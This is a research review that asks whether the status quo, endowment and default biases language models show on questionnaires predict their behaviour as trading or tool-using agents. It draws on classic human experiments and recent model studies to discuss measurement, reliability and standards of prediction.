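# Whether biases that language models show in questionnaires predict their behavior as agents

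## What the biases are and what it would mean to predict them

People tend to favor an option because it is already in place (status quo bias), because they already own it (the endowment effect), or because it is preselected (the default effect). More recently, researchers have looked for these biases in large language models, usually with questionnaires. The model reads a short hypothetical scenario, called a vignette, and picks an option or names a price. Companies also use these models as agents that buy and sell, edit files and change settings, where their choices have consequences that questionnaire answers do not. It is unclear whether a bias score from a questionnaire predicts anything about how a model behaves as an agent, and "predicts" can mean several things.

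### Three biases

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option because it is the current one, more often than the effort or expense of switching would justify. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich at the same diner every working day for 26 years. One day he ordered chicken salad, and he ate that every working day afterward.

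The anecdote proves little, since the man may have liked ham. To separate liking from inertia, Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote each of their vignettes in two versions. In the neutral version of one vignette, the reader inherits a sum of money and chooses among four investments. In the other version, the reader inherits a portfolio already placed largely in one of the four, and reads that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. They varied which investment was inherited, so that each of the four served as the status quo. The bias is the difference between the share of people who pick an option when it is the status quo and the share who pick it in the neutral version. They estimate that an option chosen by 50% of people in a neutral choice between two would be chosen by 59% as the status quo, and that one chosen by 25% in a neutral choice among four would be chosen by 38.5%.

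People show the endowment effect when they ask more for a thing because they own it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and, when it reached $200 at auction, would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. Researchers usually measure the effect as the lowest price at which someone would sell minus the highest price at which someone would buy. That gap can also reflect haggling habits, or sellers being richer at the start because they already own the item, so one experiment in the paper added a third group, called choosers. Sellers owned a mug and named a price for it. Choosers owned nothing and said, at each price, whether they would rather receive the mug or the money. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for sellers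 and $3.12 for choosers, close to the $2.87 for buyers.

Models' biases may not run in the same direction as people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, when the wording was emotionally neutral, every model tested named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer.

The default effect is choosing an option more often because it is preselected. The standard example is the organ donor form, which may read "check here if you want to be a donor" or "check here if you don't". In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets and found that preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, although ten of the datasets showed no significant effect and two showed a reversed one. They trace the effect to three causes: people may read the default as a recommendation, they may treat it as something they already have, and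 accepting it takes less effort. Only the second resembles the endowment effect, so a default effect in a model need not share a cause with the other two biases.

### When staying put is reasonable

People often have good reasons to keep their current option, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser list the main ones. The losses from switching may outweigh the gains. Finding a better alternative may take a long and uncertain search, so a person who owns a reliable car does well to buy the same model again. Analysis also takes effort, so someone who has worked through a decision once may stick with the result until circumstances change. Finally, an earlier choice can be evidence about which option is best. A manager who takes over an unexplained budget may infer that someone had good reasons for the figures.

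Their vignettes removed the switching costs, but they concede that the last kind of reasoning could have influenced some of the answers, including those to the budget question. Agents regularly face situations where such reasoning applies. If a company asks an agent to tidy up a program that relies on an old database, replacing the database would take many steps and might break something, and the old choice may serve a need that nobody wrote into the instructions. Leaving it alone therefore doesn't show bias. Researchers can count inertia as bias only after removing both the switching costs and the information that the existing choice might carry, which is much easier in a paragraph of text than in a working environment.

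Some theorists go further and doubt that the remainder is a mistake. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that people with incomplete preferences, who do not rank certain options against each other, can keep whatever they have without acting against their self-interest. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. *There are no coherence theorems* explains how a small bribe can distinguish this from indifference. An indifferent agent will switch options for an extra dollar, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may not. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, defends some status quo bias on the different ground that a bias toward existing things of value can be rational. We can test prediction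 without settling this dispute, by measuring the smallest bribe that makes a model switch in a vignette and checking whether it matches the smallest bribe that makes the model switch in a trading account.

### From a vignette to an agent

A language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the definition that the software developer Simon Willison favors. The model requests an action, such as a search or a sell order. The surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model then generates its next output. An episode is one continuous run from the first instruction to the last action. The agent's state is whatever carries over from step to step, such as holdings, past actions and notes.

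Four steps lead from the questionnaire to an agent of this kind. Take the inherited shares as the running case.

1. A hypothetical answer. The model reads that it has inherited shares in Company A and writes "keep" or "sell". The exchange ends there.
2. A choice that the model must then carry out. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had models choose between, say, 20 and 40 temperature conversions and then do the ones they chose. A version for status quo bias could assign one task at the start and offer a swap.
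3. A tool action in an environment. The model has a brokerage account, finds the shares among the account data, and must send an order if anything is to change.
4. Holdings kept across an episode. The model bought the shares itself in round 3 and decides again in round 20, with the purchase and the later prices in its record. The disposition effect, selling assets that have gained more readily than assets that have lost, belongs here; *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports it among model agents in a simulated market.

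(Usage differs on where "revealed preference" begins: Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, apply the term to answers about detailed scenarios, whereas Wang and colleagues reserve it for choices with consequences.)

Each step adds causes of inertia. A vignette lists the alternatives, and the model has to pick one. An agent managing a brokerage account can always do nothing, which takes no tool call, and it may do so without ever considering a change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser likewise expected people to show more status quo bias in life than in their questionnaire, partly because people making real decisions often don't see that they have a choice, and partly because they have lived with the current option and may have defended it to others.

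In a long episode, an agent's earlier choices stay in view, much as people live with theirs. Gu and colleagues advise a fresh session for every prompt, because a model that sees its earlier answer in the same conversation often gives answers consistent with it. A fresh session removes that influence from a questionnaire, but in an episode the influence is part of what researchers want to measure. Episodes can also weaken a bias, since an agent instructed to trade may treat activity as its job and sell things it would have kept in a questionnaire. So we can't safely assume that vignettes understate an agent's bias, even if Samuelson and Zeckhauser were right that they understate people's.

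Trading shows why these biases matter in practice. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive to the agent but together return it to its starting position with less money. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean meets a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three swaps at $20 each return the professor to contract A, $60 poorer. An agent reluctant enough to part with what it holds refuses the first swap, and a commenter on *Why Subagents?* describes status quo bias as a defense that takes less computation than keeping track of every preference. The same reluctance also makes an agent miss good trades. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which 22 mugs were given to students at random. About half the mugs would have gone to students who valued them less than the others did, so about 11 should have changed hands, but in four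 rounds only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. Anyone who gives an agent a budget would want to know in advance how reluctant it is to trade, and a questionnaire is a much cheaper way to find out than observing the agent at work. A vignette takes one short answer, while an episode can run to hundreds of steps, each of which costs money. Wang and colleagues cut off their longest tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments) of output to avoid the cost of full-length answers.

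### Four standards of prediction

A questionnaire could predict an agent's bias in any of four senses.

- Direction: on average, models lean toward the current option in both settings.
- Size: the average bias is equally large in both.
- Ranking: models that score higher on the questionnaire are also more biased as agents.
- Response to change: something that lowers the questionnaire score, such as a new instruction or further training, also lowers the bias in action.

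Different users need the questionnaire to predict different things about an agent's bias. Predicting its direction is enough for a general warning that agents may cling to what they hold. Someone who sets a trading limit needs to know the size of the bias. A company choosing among five models needs to know how their biases rank. A developer who uses the questionnaire to track progress in training the bias away needs changes in the answers to predict changes in the agent's behavior.

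A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model's score is how many percentage points more often it chooses an option when the question presents that option as the current one than when the wording is neutral.

| Model | Questionnaire score | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 10 |
| E | 50 | 40 |

Both columns average 30, so they agree on the direction and average size of the bias. But the questionnaire scores don't predict how the models rank as agents. Multiplying each model's distance from the average in one column by its distance in the other gives 200, −200, 0, −200 and 200, which sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. A company that picked model A for its low questionnaire score would get an agent with a bias of 20, while model D, with the second-highest questionnaire score, would have given it 10.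 As forecasts of each model's bias as an agent, the questionnaire scores miss by 16 points on average, whereas guessing 30 for every model would miss by 12.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the five agents scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ranking would be perfect but the size would be wrong by a factor of ten. A perfect ranking also doesn't guarantee that the questionnaire will predict how an agent responds to a change. Suppose weaker models are more biased in both settings because they are weaker, and a developer adds an instruction to disregard which option is current. The model follows it in the vignette, where the current option is labeled, but doesn't apply it to a row of account data forty steps into an episode. The questionnaire score falls, but the agent trades as before. To test this standard, a researcher has to make the change and measure both settings again, because comparing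 unchanged models doesn't show the effect of a change.

Ranking is also difficult in real studies because they compare few models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of zero runs from about −0.88 to 0.88. With 20, the number that Wang and colleagues tested, it still runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. Noise in the scores also weakens the observed correlation. If each measure correlates only 0.5 with its own repetition, the two will tend to correlate at no more than 0.5 with each other, even when the underlying biases are perfectly correlated. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the questionnaire measures the wrong thing, or only that the scores are noisy. Repeating each measure on the same models helps distinguish these explanations.

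### What a matched test must hold fixed

If a model shows a bias of 40 on a questionnaire and 10 as an agent, the gap can be attributed to acting only if seven other things are the same in both settings: the model, the asset, the wording, the order of the options, the cost of switching, the reasoning effort, and whether the model chooses for itself or for a user. Both settings also need a neutral version in which no option is the current one. Otherwise, a preference for bonds will look like inertia in any setting where the model starts with bonds.

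The endowment effect depends on the asset. Before the mug markets, the same students traded tokens whose cash values the experimenters had told them, and those markets cleared almost exactly as theory predicts. Kahneman and colleagues expect loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, mainly in owners of goods bought for use rather than resale. If a questionnaire asks a model about mugs and the agent task has it trade shares, the comparison is therefore between a good that tends to produce the effect in people and one that may not.

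Question wording and option order pose problems specific to testing models. Gu and colleagues, who tested models from early 2025, found that a minor change in a prompt's format could often flip the choice, so they averaged over ten paraphrases of each base question. Wang and colleagues found that several of their models strongly favored options in a particular position, and randomized the order. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always printed the status quo option first, so on their form a model that favors option A would appear strongly biased toward the status quo, and one that favors option B would appear biased against it.

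A vignette can rule out switching costs by stating that fees are insignificant. In an environment, the researcher has to make switching as easy as not switching, for instance by requiring the agent to send one order whether it keeps the shares or sells them. Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts, is easy to overlook because vignettes lend themselves to quick answers, while agents often run with long reasoning. Researchers should treat the same model at two settings as two models until someone shows that they behave the same way.

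It also matters whose choice the model is making. An agent that manages a user's shares has a reason to keep them that it would not have with its own shares, because the user presumably wanted them. Acting on that information can make a careful agent look biased toward the status quo. A model may also be imitating a person's choices. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that models reproduce human status quo bias in simulated dialogues with little prompting. This shows how well they imitate people, but it does not settle what they do when they choose for themselves or for a user.

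The wording cannot stay identical from vignette to episode, because an agent learns what it holds from account data, not from a sentence about a great-uncle's will. The best available remedy is to move from the vignette to the episode in steps, keeping the same shares and the same neutral version at each step, so that a difference in results between neighboring steps has few possible causes.

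## What studies of people found when they compared questionnaires with real choices

Early surveys found that people demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and many economists dismissed the result as a survey artifact, according to *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011). Other researchers checked questionnaire answers against employment records or ran experiments with real mugs, chocolate and cash. The average biases mostly kept their direction when the choices became real, but their size varied a lot. It was much harder to predict which individuals would be most biased.

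### Vignettes and employment records

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave vignettes to 486 students, who were not paid for their answers. One question asked them to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average. When the previous figure was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The status quo influenced their answers, but the average allocations were still far from it.

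The bias was less consistent when the students had created the status quo themselves. In a two-stage problem, they leased aircraft for a regional airline, then chose again for the following year under a different economic forecast, with no cost of switching. In one version, 87% of students leased a large fleet under the good forecast when it came first, but only 66% did when it followed a bad year. Two of the four versions showed significant anchoring of this kind, and one of the other two showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Of the problems in the questionnaire, this one most resembles an agent's episode, and it gave the weakest evidence of the bias.

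Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied real choices using the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees. Only about 3% switched plans in a typical year, though the others may have stayed because they liked their plans as well as out of inertia. New employees had no current plan, so their choices can stand in for answers to the neutral version of a vignette. In 1980, 62% of enrollees had the Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and rival plans became more popular over the following years. If long-standing employees had reconsidered without favoring their current plan, they should have chosen much like new employees of the same age.

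They did not, and the vignettes give a rough forecast of the difference. Across the vignettes, the percentage of people who chose an option when it was the status quo was about 17.7 plus 0.83 times the percentage who chose it in the neutral version. The third column below applies that equation to the new employees' figures.

| Age | New employees choosing Blue Cross | Forecast from the vignettes | Actual share among those enrolled by 1979 |
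|---|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 23% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 28% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 37% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 38% | 50.0% |

The forecast is too low in every row, even though it assumes that all the long-standing employees started with Blue Cross. This fits the paper's claim that vignettes understate the bias in real life. However, some of the excess is probably not bias. The vignettes ruled out switching costs, whereas an employee who left Blue Cross for a rival plan might also have had to leave a familiar doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 members (about 5% of all enrollees) who had seemed stuck in the old plan moved to it within a year.

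The pension records are harder to interpret. Members of TIAA-CREF, a retirement fund for teachers with some 850,000 participants, could change how their new contributions were split between bonds and stocks every year for free. Only 28% had ever done so. But new and long-standing members of the same age mostly chose similar splits. Among those in their thirties, 49% of new members and 48% of long-standing ones divided their money equally. The gaps were larger among members over 50. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that the comparison can reveal bias only if newcomers' preferences change over time. The records show that most members never changed their split, but they offer little clear evidence of bias. A log showing that an agent usually left its holdings unchanged would be just as ambiguous.

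The students who answered the vignettes and the employees in the records were different people. The comparison can therefore test whether the bias has the same direction and roughly the same size in both settings, but not whether people who showed more bias on the questionnaire were also more likely to keep their health plans.

### Mugs, chocolate and cash

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) tested choices between real objects. He gave 76 students a coffee mug, had them fill in a short form, and then offered to swap the mug for a Swiss chocolate bar. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. Students only had to hold up a piece of colored paper to trade. A third group of 55 started with neither and chose one.

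Of the students who started with nothing, 56% picked the mug. Of those who already had a mug, 89% kept it, and only 10% of those who had chocolate gave it up for a mug. In a second experiment, again with real payments, Knetsch asked students for the worst trade they would accept. Students who started with chocolate bars valued them at $1.83 on average, while those who started with dollar bills valued the chocolate bars at $0.90.

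The mug markets described earlier come from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, which also tested whether practice removes the effect. The same 44 students then traded boxed pens, reaching 41% of the predicted volume, compared with 20% for the mugs. They repeated the mug and pen markets four times each, and trade did not increase. Across the first four experiments combined, trade reached 91% of the predicted volume for cash-value tokens and 31% for ordinary goods.

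Students were also reluctant to sell when they bargained face to face. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed on a price for a ticket that was worth $2 more to the buyer than to the seller. When the same pairs bargained over a chocolate bar, only 7 agreed. Without an endowment effect, the expected number of trades was 17.5.

People also ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it when their answers have real consequences, though the consequences can change the size of the gap. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler discuss an earlier study of how much people valued trees in a park. In the first round of hypothetical survey answers, the mean selling price was 77 times the mean buying price. The ratio was 6.1 in the first auction that could bind the participants and 5.6 in the last.

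Hypothetical questions distort prices more generally. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated values about threefold when the choice was hypothetical. The overstatement differed between buying and selling prices, and between public and private goods. If a questionnaire inflates selling prices more than buying prices, or the reverse, it changes the gap used to estimate the endowment effect, even when people's attachment to what they own stays the same.

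### Experience, procedure and context

In a 2003 study of people who traded sports cards and memorabilia, List found that newcomers showed the usual endowment effect, a reluctance to trade away things they own, but experienced traders showed no significant effect. Experience might remove the bias, or people who dislike parting with things might not become experienced traders.

List later separated the two explanations by assigning experience at random. At a card show near Chicago he recruited 60 people who did not normally trade, gave each a piece of memorabilia, and offered to exchange it for another. He then gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and other items, and rewarded them with a lottery ticket for every trade they made in the market. At the start, 10% of this group and 13% of the others accepted the exchange. Five months later, when he repeated the test with new goods, 55%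 and 21% did.

List cautions that the sample was small and that people he had rewarded for trading may have felt that they were expected to trade. The second concern applies equally to agents instructed to trade. Even so, two groups with nearly the same score in September behaved quite differently in February, so a bias score can become outdated within months.

List also suggests that researchers could correct stated prices instead of discarding them. In his earlier data, experienced traders asked about $17 less than newcomers when selling but offered only $2 to $4 more when buying, so he tentatively proposes a weighted average with 17 parts buying price and 3 parts selling price. If someone would buy at $10 and sell at $30, their estimated true value would be $13. The weights come from one kind of good, so researchers would need to check them against real trades before using them for another.

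Researchers have argued for longer about procedure. To get honest prices, experimenters often ask people for the lowest price they would accept, then draw an offer at random. In Knetsch's practice question, a ticket is worth $2.50 and the random offer will be a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. The best answer is $3. Someone who writes $4, perhaps from a habit of haggling, will miss a profitable sale if the offer is $3. Many people don't see this at first. Knetsch stopped the experiment in four groups because more than a quarter of the participants got the practice question wrong.

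Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that such misunderstandings produced the gap. In a 2005 experiment, they trained people thoroughly in the pricing procedure, with paid practice rounds, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) used the same procedures and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that the lottery rounds were the practice, so people were untrained when they started them, and that their own claim had covered only goods such as mugs.

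Later attempts to replicate the mug result have produced conflicting findings. *Does anonymity affect the willingness to accept and willingness to pay gap?* reports a gap under conventional procedures and none under Plott and Zeiler's, whether or not participants were anonymous, which suggests that Plott and Zeiler's training removed the gap. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used the training and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had made no plainly bad choices in the practice rounds.

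The token markets are also evidence against confusion as the only explanation, since people traded tokens almost perfectly under rules that produced few mug trades. But the form states what a token is worth, so someone who only partly understands the procedure may still price it correctly. The evidence is consistent with both a real endowment effect and an effect of how researchers ask for prices. A questionnaire that asks for a selling price may partly measure how well the respondent understood the question.

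Default effects also vary with setting. In the studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental choices. The average effect is therefore at best a rough guide to how much a new default will change choices.

The conversation before a vignette can affect how people respond to it. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a chatbot to give 1,648 people six classic choice problems, three of them adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser. Participants showed status quo bias, as they had in the original study nearly four decades earlier. Some participants first worked through a chain of comparisons, such as one musician playing as many shows as a second for half the pay of a third. This mental load strengthened the biases in some of the problems but not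 in others.

### From the average to one person

None of the experiments described so far identifies which people are biased. In Knetsch's mug group, 89 of every 100 students kept the mug, and about 56 would have picked it anyway. Ownership therefore accounts for about 33, but we can't tell which 33 because each student made only one choice.

The average can still predict what people will do. A guess that each of Knetsch's owners would keep what they had would have been right about nine times in ten. But that guess is the same for every owner, so it doesn't distinguish the more attached owners from the less attached. It is also much less useful when the effect is small. In the typical two-option vignette, where the status quo label raises an option's share from 50% to 59%, guessing that a given person will choose that option is wrong 41% of the time.

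Studies that measure the same people in several ways find that the measures often disagree. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 1,507 adults who were given 39 measures of risk taking. Questionnaires about people's own risk taking agreed fairly well with one another and were stable over six months. Behavioral tasks, such as choosing between gambles, agreed only weakly with the questionnaires. Noise in the tasks explains part of this, because the tasks also agreed weakly with each other and were less stable.

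Noise in a measure can hide the differences between people without hiding their average. Suppose people's true biases average 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, and measuring each person once adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 people, the average measured bias would be about ten standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence of a bias on average. But reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, would be only 2² / (2² + 10²), or about 0.04. Two such measures would correlate at about 0.04 even if they captured exactly the same trait. Smaller differences between people would make the average easier to establish but would also make people harder to rank.

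In that example, averaging 25 measurements per person would raise the reliability to 0.5, and averaging 100 would raise it to 0.8. But averaging only reduces noise, so it does not help when two measures capture different things, as buying and selling prices seem to.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017, *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept are Probably Less Correlated than You Think*) asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults how much they would pay for a lottery ticket and how much they would accept to sell it, with real money at stake. The two prices had a slightly negative correlation, although people who like the ticket more would be expected to name higher prices in both roles. In published experiments with students, the correlation was about 0.15 to 0.2. Each price was fairly stable when the researchers asked again later, so noise can't be the whole explanation.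 The size of a person's endowment effect, the gap between their selling and buying prices, was also unrelated to individual measures of loss aversion, although loss aversion is the standard explanation of the average effect.

This makes it hard to predict behavior in one setting from behavior in another. The price a person would pay for a ticket and the price they would sell it for are very similar measures, yet one is a poor predictor of the other. A vignette about an inheritance and a decision in a brokerage account have much less in common, so answers to the vignette probably predict the decision even less well.

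### How far the human record applies to models

If models resembled people, a bias that showed up in vignettes would probably also show up in real choices, on average. It could be several times larger or smaller there, and the models with the highest questionnaire scores might not be the most biased agents. But models differ from people in ways that affect all three expectations.

Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, in fresh sessions, with and without a status quo label. This largely solves the noise problem and lets them measure the bias of a single model, which Knetsch could not do for a single student. In the example above, 1,000 measurements per model would raise the reliability to about 0.98. If a precise questionnaire score still didn't match an equally precise score from the agent, random error would no longer be a plausible explanation. However, a ranking would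 still rest on only a few models, no matter how many times each was run.

Language models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments, whereas many of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students did not notice that the wording favored one option and were surprised to hear of the bias afterward. A model may recognize the great-uncle's inheritance or the coffee mug and reproduce the famous result, or it may give the answer that a textbook calls rational. Neither response helps much in predicting what the model will do with account data that doesn't resemble a known experiment. New vignettes reduce this problem, although a model may still recognize the general type of question.

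The biggest difference between Knetsch's students and a model may be ownership. The students could take the mug home. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested whether expecting to own something is enough to produce the effect. They treated a mug and a pen alike except for the probability that the participant would end up with each, and found no sign that expectations alone produced any of Knetsch's result. When a model is told that it owns a mug, the mug is only an entry in a record, and the model usually holds such entries for someone else or in order to sell them later. In that respect its holdings are closer to the tokens, which people traded with hardly any reluctance, than to the mugs. If a model is still reluctant to trade, the cause may be something the human experiments never tested, such as imitation of human writing or a tendency to repeat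 its own earlier choices.

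## What one-shot prompts show about status quo and endowment effects in models

Researchers have given language models several of the human questionnaires, some almost unchanged and some heavily rewritten. Models often answer differently when researchers describe an option as the current one or tell the model that it owns something. But their answers do not always shift the way people's do, and the same bias can have opposite signs on two questionnaires.

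### Status quo bias in two questionnaires

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave five models one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's budget questions, in which a highway safety commission must choose among four ways to divide its money between safer cars and safer roads. They presented each split in turn as the current budget, and the models answered every version without any memory of the others.

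With each question, the model also received one of twelve opinions about the importance of car and road safety and a statement that it did or did not own a car, so each model played 24 different respondents.

All five models favored whichever split was current. Horton and colleagues express the bias as a logit coefficient, where 0 means no bias. The status quo label multiplies a split's odds against any other split by *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. This factor is about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. If the four splits were equally popular without the label, each would get 25% of the choices. The last column shows the share the current split would then get with the label.

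| Model | Coefficient | Implied share for the current split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.91 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 31% |

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimate for people was 38.5% across all their vignettes. Compared with that estimate, four of the models were slightly more biased than people, and GPT-4o was less biased.

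A much larger study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of questions for each bias. The questions come from 200 business situations, such as a manager deciding whether a drug should go on to the next phase of trials. In the status quo test, the model rates its preference between two options on a seven-point scale. One version of the question labels the first option the status quo, and the other labels the second. A biased model's preference shifts toward the option with that label. On average, the models' preferences shifted strongly the other way, toward change.

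### Selling for less than one would pay

To measure the endowment effect, Malberg and colleagues ask the model to choose a selling price and a buying price from a scale of eleven percentages. The score is the selling price minus the buying price, divided by the larger of the two, so it runs from −1 to 1. A model that would sell at 60% and buy at 40% scores (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. The score depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so selling at 20% and buying at 10% scores 0.5, as does selling at 80% and buying at 40%.

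GPT-4o scored 0.06, about the score of a model that sells at 50 and buys at 47. The median prices in the human mug experiment would give a score of 0.60.

The reversed gap in *Sparks of Rationality* is much larger than GPT-4o's small positive one. The paper tested small models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, along with Llama 3.1, on everyday goods such as a plain mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In the selling question, the model has just been given the item, and in the buying question, it does not own it. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. Malberg's formula gives −0.34 for those averages.

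If Qwen3-4B acted on these prices, a trader could easily exploit it by repeatedly buying the item from it for $5.17 and selling it back for $7.89, making $2.72 each time. This money pump works because the model's selling price is lower than its buying price.

One possible explanation is that the model reads "selling" as getting rid of something unwanted. To test this, the researchers told Qwen3-4B either that it had bought the item and now wanted to be rid of it, or that the item was an unexpected gift which someone else wanted to buy. The selling price was $3.84 with the first wording and $4.13 with the second. This small increase fits the explanation, but both prices were still far below $7.89. The researchers also suggest that models trained to be helpful name a fair price even when asked for a self-interested one. This would produce the reversal because a generous seller asks for less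 and a generous buyer offers more, but the experiments do not test the idea directly.

The measure is also sensitive to wording. The three selling prices span $1.33, about half the gap they are meant to help measure.

### Financial vignettes

Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make decisions about invented investments. All four models were old by late 2026. Yee and Sharma measured the disposition effect by dividing the probability that a model sells an asset that has gained value by the probability that it sells one that has lost value. They report ratios from 0.01 to 0.21, against a human benchmark of 1.6, and count this as less bias than people show.

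A ratio of 1 is neutral, so GPT-4o's ratio of 0.06 means that it was about 17 times as likely to sell a loser as a winner. On a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equally large changes, its ratio is six times as far from neutral as the human ratio, and in the opposite direction. Malberg and colleagues also found a strongly negative disposition effect on average, so models preferred to sell their losers in two quite different questionnaires. But *Dissecting AI Trading* reports the ordinary human pattern among model agents in a simulated market. The models and prompts may differ, but similar results across questionnaires don't guarantee that agents will behave the same way.

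Yee and Sharma measured loss aversion with coin flips in which the model could lose $100 or win some other amount. Their human benchmark is a coefficient of 2.25, which means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, so a person would want to win at least $225 before accepting the flip. The four models' coefficients ranged from 1.12 to 1.90, which correspond to minimum wins of $112 to $190.

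Whether this makes them less loss averse than people depends on which estimate of human loss aversion is used. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite three meta-analyses, with estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Compared with the 1.31 estimate, two of the four models are less loss averse than people and two are more so.

### What follows when questionnaires disagree

If one questionnaire gives a model a positive score for status quo bias and another gives it a negative score, at most one of them can predict the direction of its bias in a particular job, because an agent can't on average lean both toward the current option and away from it. Both could be wrong if the agent has no bias in that job. Each could also be right about a different job, for instance if the model favors keeping public budgets as they are but favors change in business. A user would still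 need to know which questionnaire resembles the job, and the scores don't contain that information.

Two questionnaires can disagree about the direction of a bias and still rank models in the same order, as they would if one scored three models at 10, 20 and 30 and the other scored them at −30, −20 and −10. Either questionnaire might then help a company choose among the models. The two status quo studies can't show whether their rankings agree, because GPT-4o is the only model both tested.

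It is also hard to tell why the two studies got different results. Horton and colleagues used four budget splits and assigned the model opinions. Malberg and colleagues used two options and a business scenario in which someone had to make a decision, which may suggest that change is called for. A researcher could find out by changing these features one at a time on the same models.

Some disagreement comes from measurement error. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models picked the first answer listed in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, which cancels such a preference on average.

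Earlier messages can also affect measured bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) reused nine of Malberg's tests, including the one for status quo bias, on eight models. In one condition, the user sent a neutral message before the question. The average size of the measured bias rose in seven models and fell in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from fifth-lowest of the eight to the lowest. The rank correlation between scores with and without the neutral message is only about 0.57, and an agent usually has far more than one message in its context when it makes a decision.

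These figures average over nine biases and ignore whether each score was positive or negative, so random answers do not average out to zero. In Malberg's 30 tests, a program that answered at random averaged 0.54 on an unsigned measure of this kind, higher than any real model. An increase after a neutral message may therefore reflect noisier answers rather than a change in bias.

Another problem is that every model in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and companies now use much newer ones as agents. In the budget question, GPT-4o showed less status quo bias than GPT-4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but the differences are a good reason to test each new model instead of relying on an older model's score.

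### Recognizing the experiment

Models' familiarity with the original experiments could explain part of the disagreement over status quo bias. The budget question dates from 1988, while GPT-4o filled in the details of Malberg's business scenarios for that study. If models repeat the published result when they recognize a question, they should show human-like bias on the old question and perhaps something else on the new ones. The two studies found this pattern, but they differ in so many other ways that it is weak evidence.

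Horton and colleagues checked for memorization, but on another vignette, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with different goods or events, plus ten designed to draw different answers. Models playing left-wing respondents still generally judged the price rises less fair than models playing right-wing ones. This makes it unlikely that the models were simply reciting the shovel study, but it isn't evidence about the budget question.

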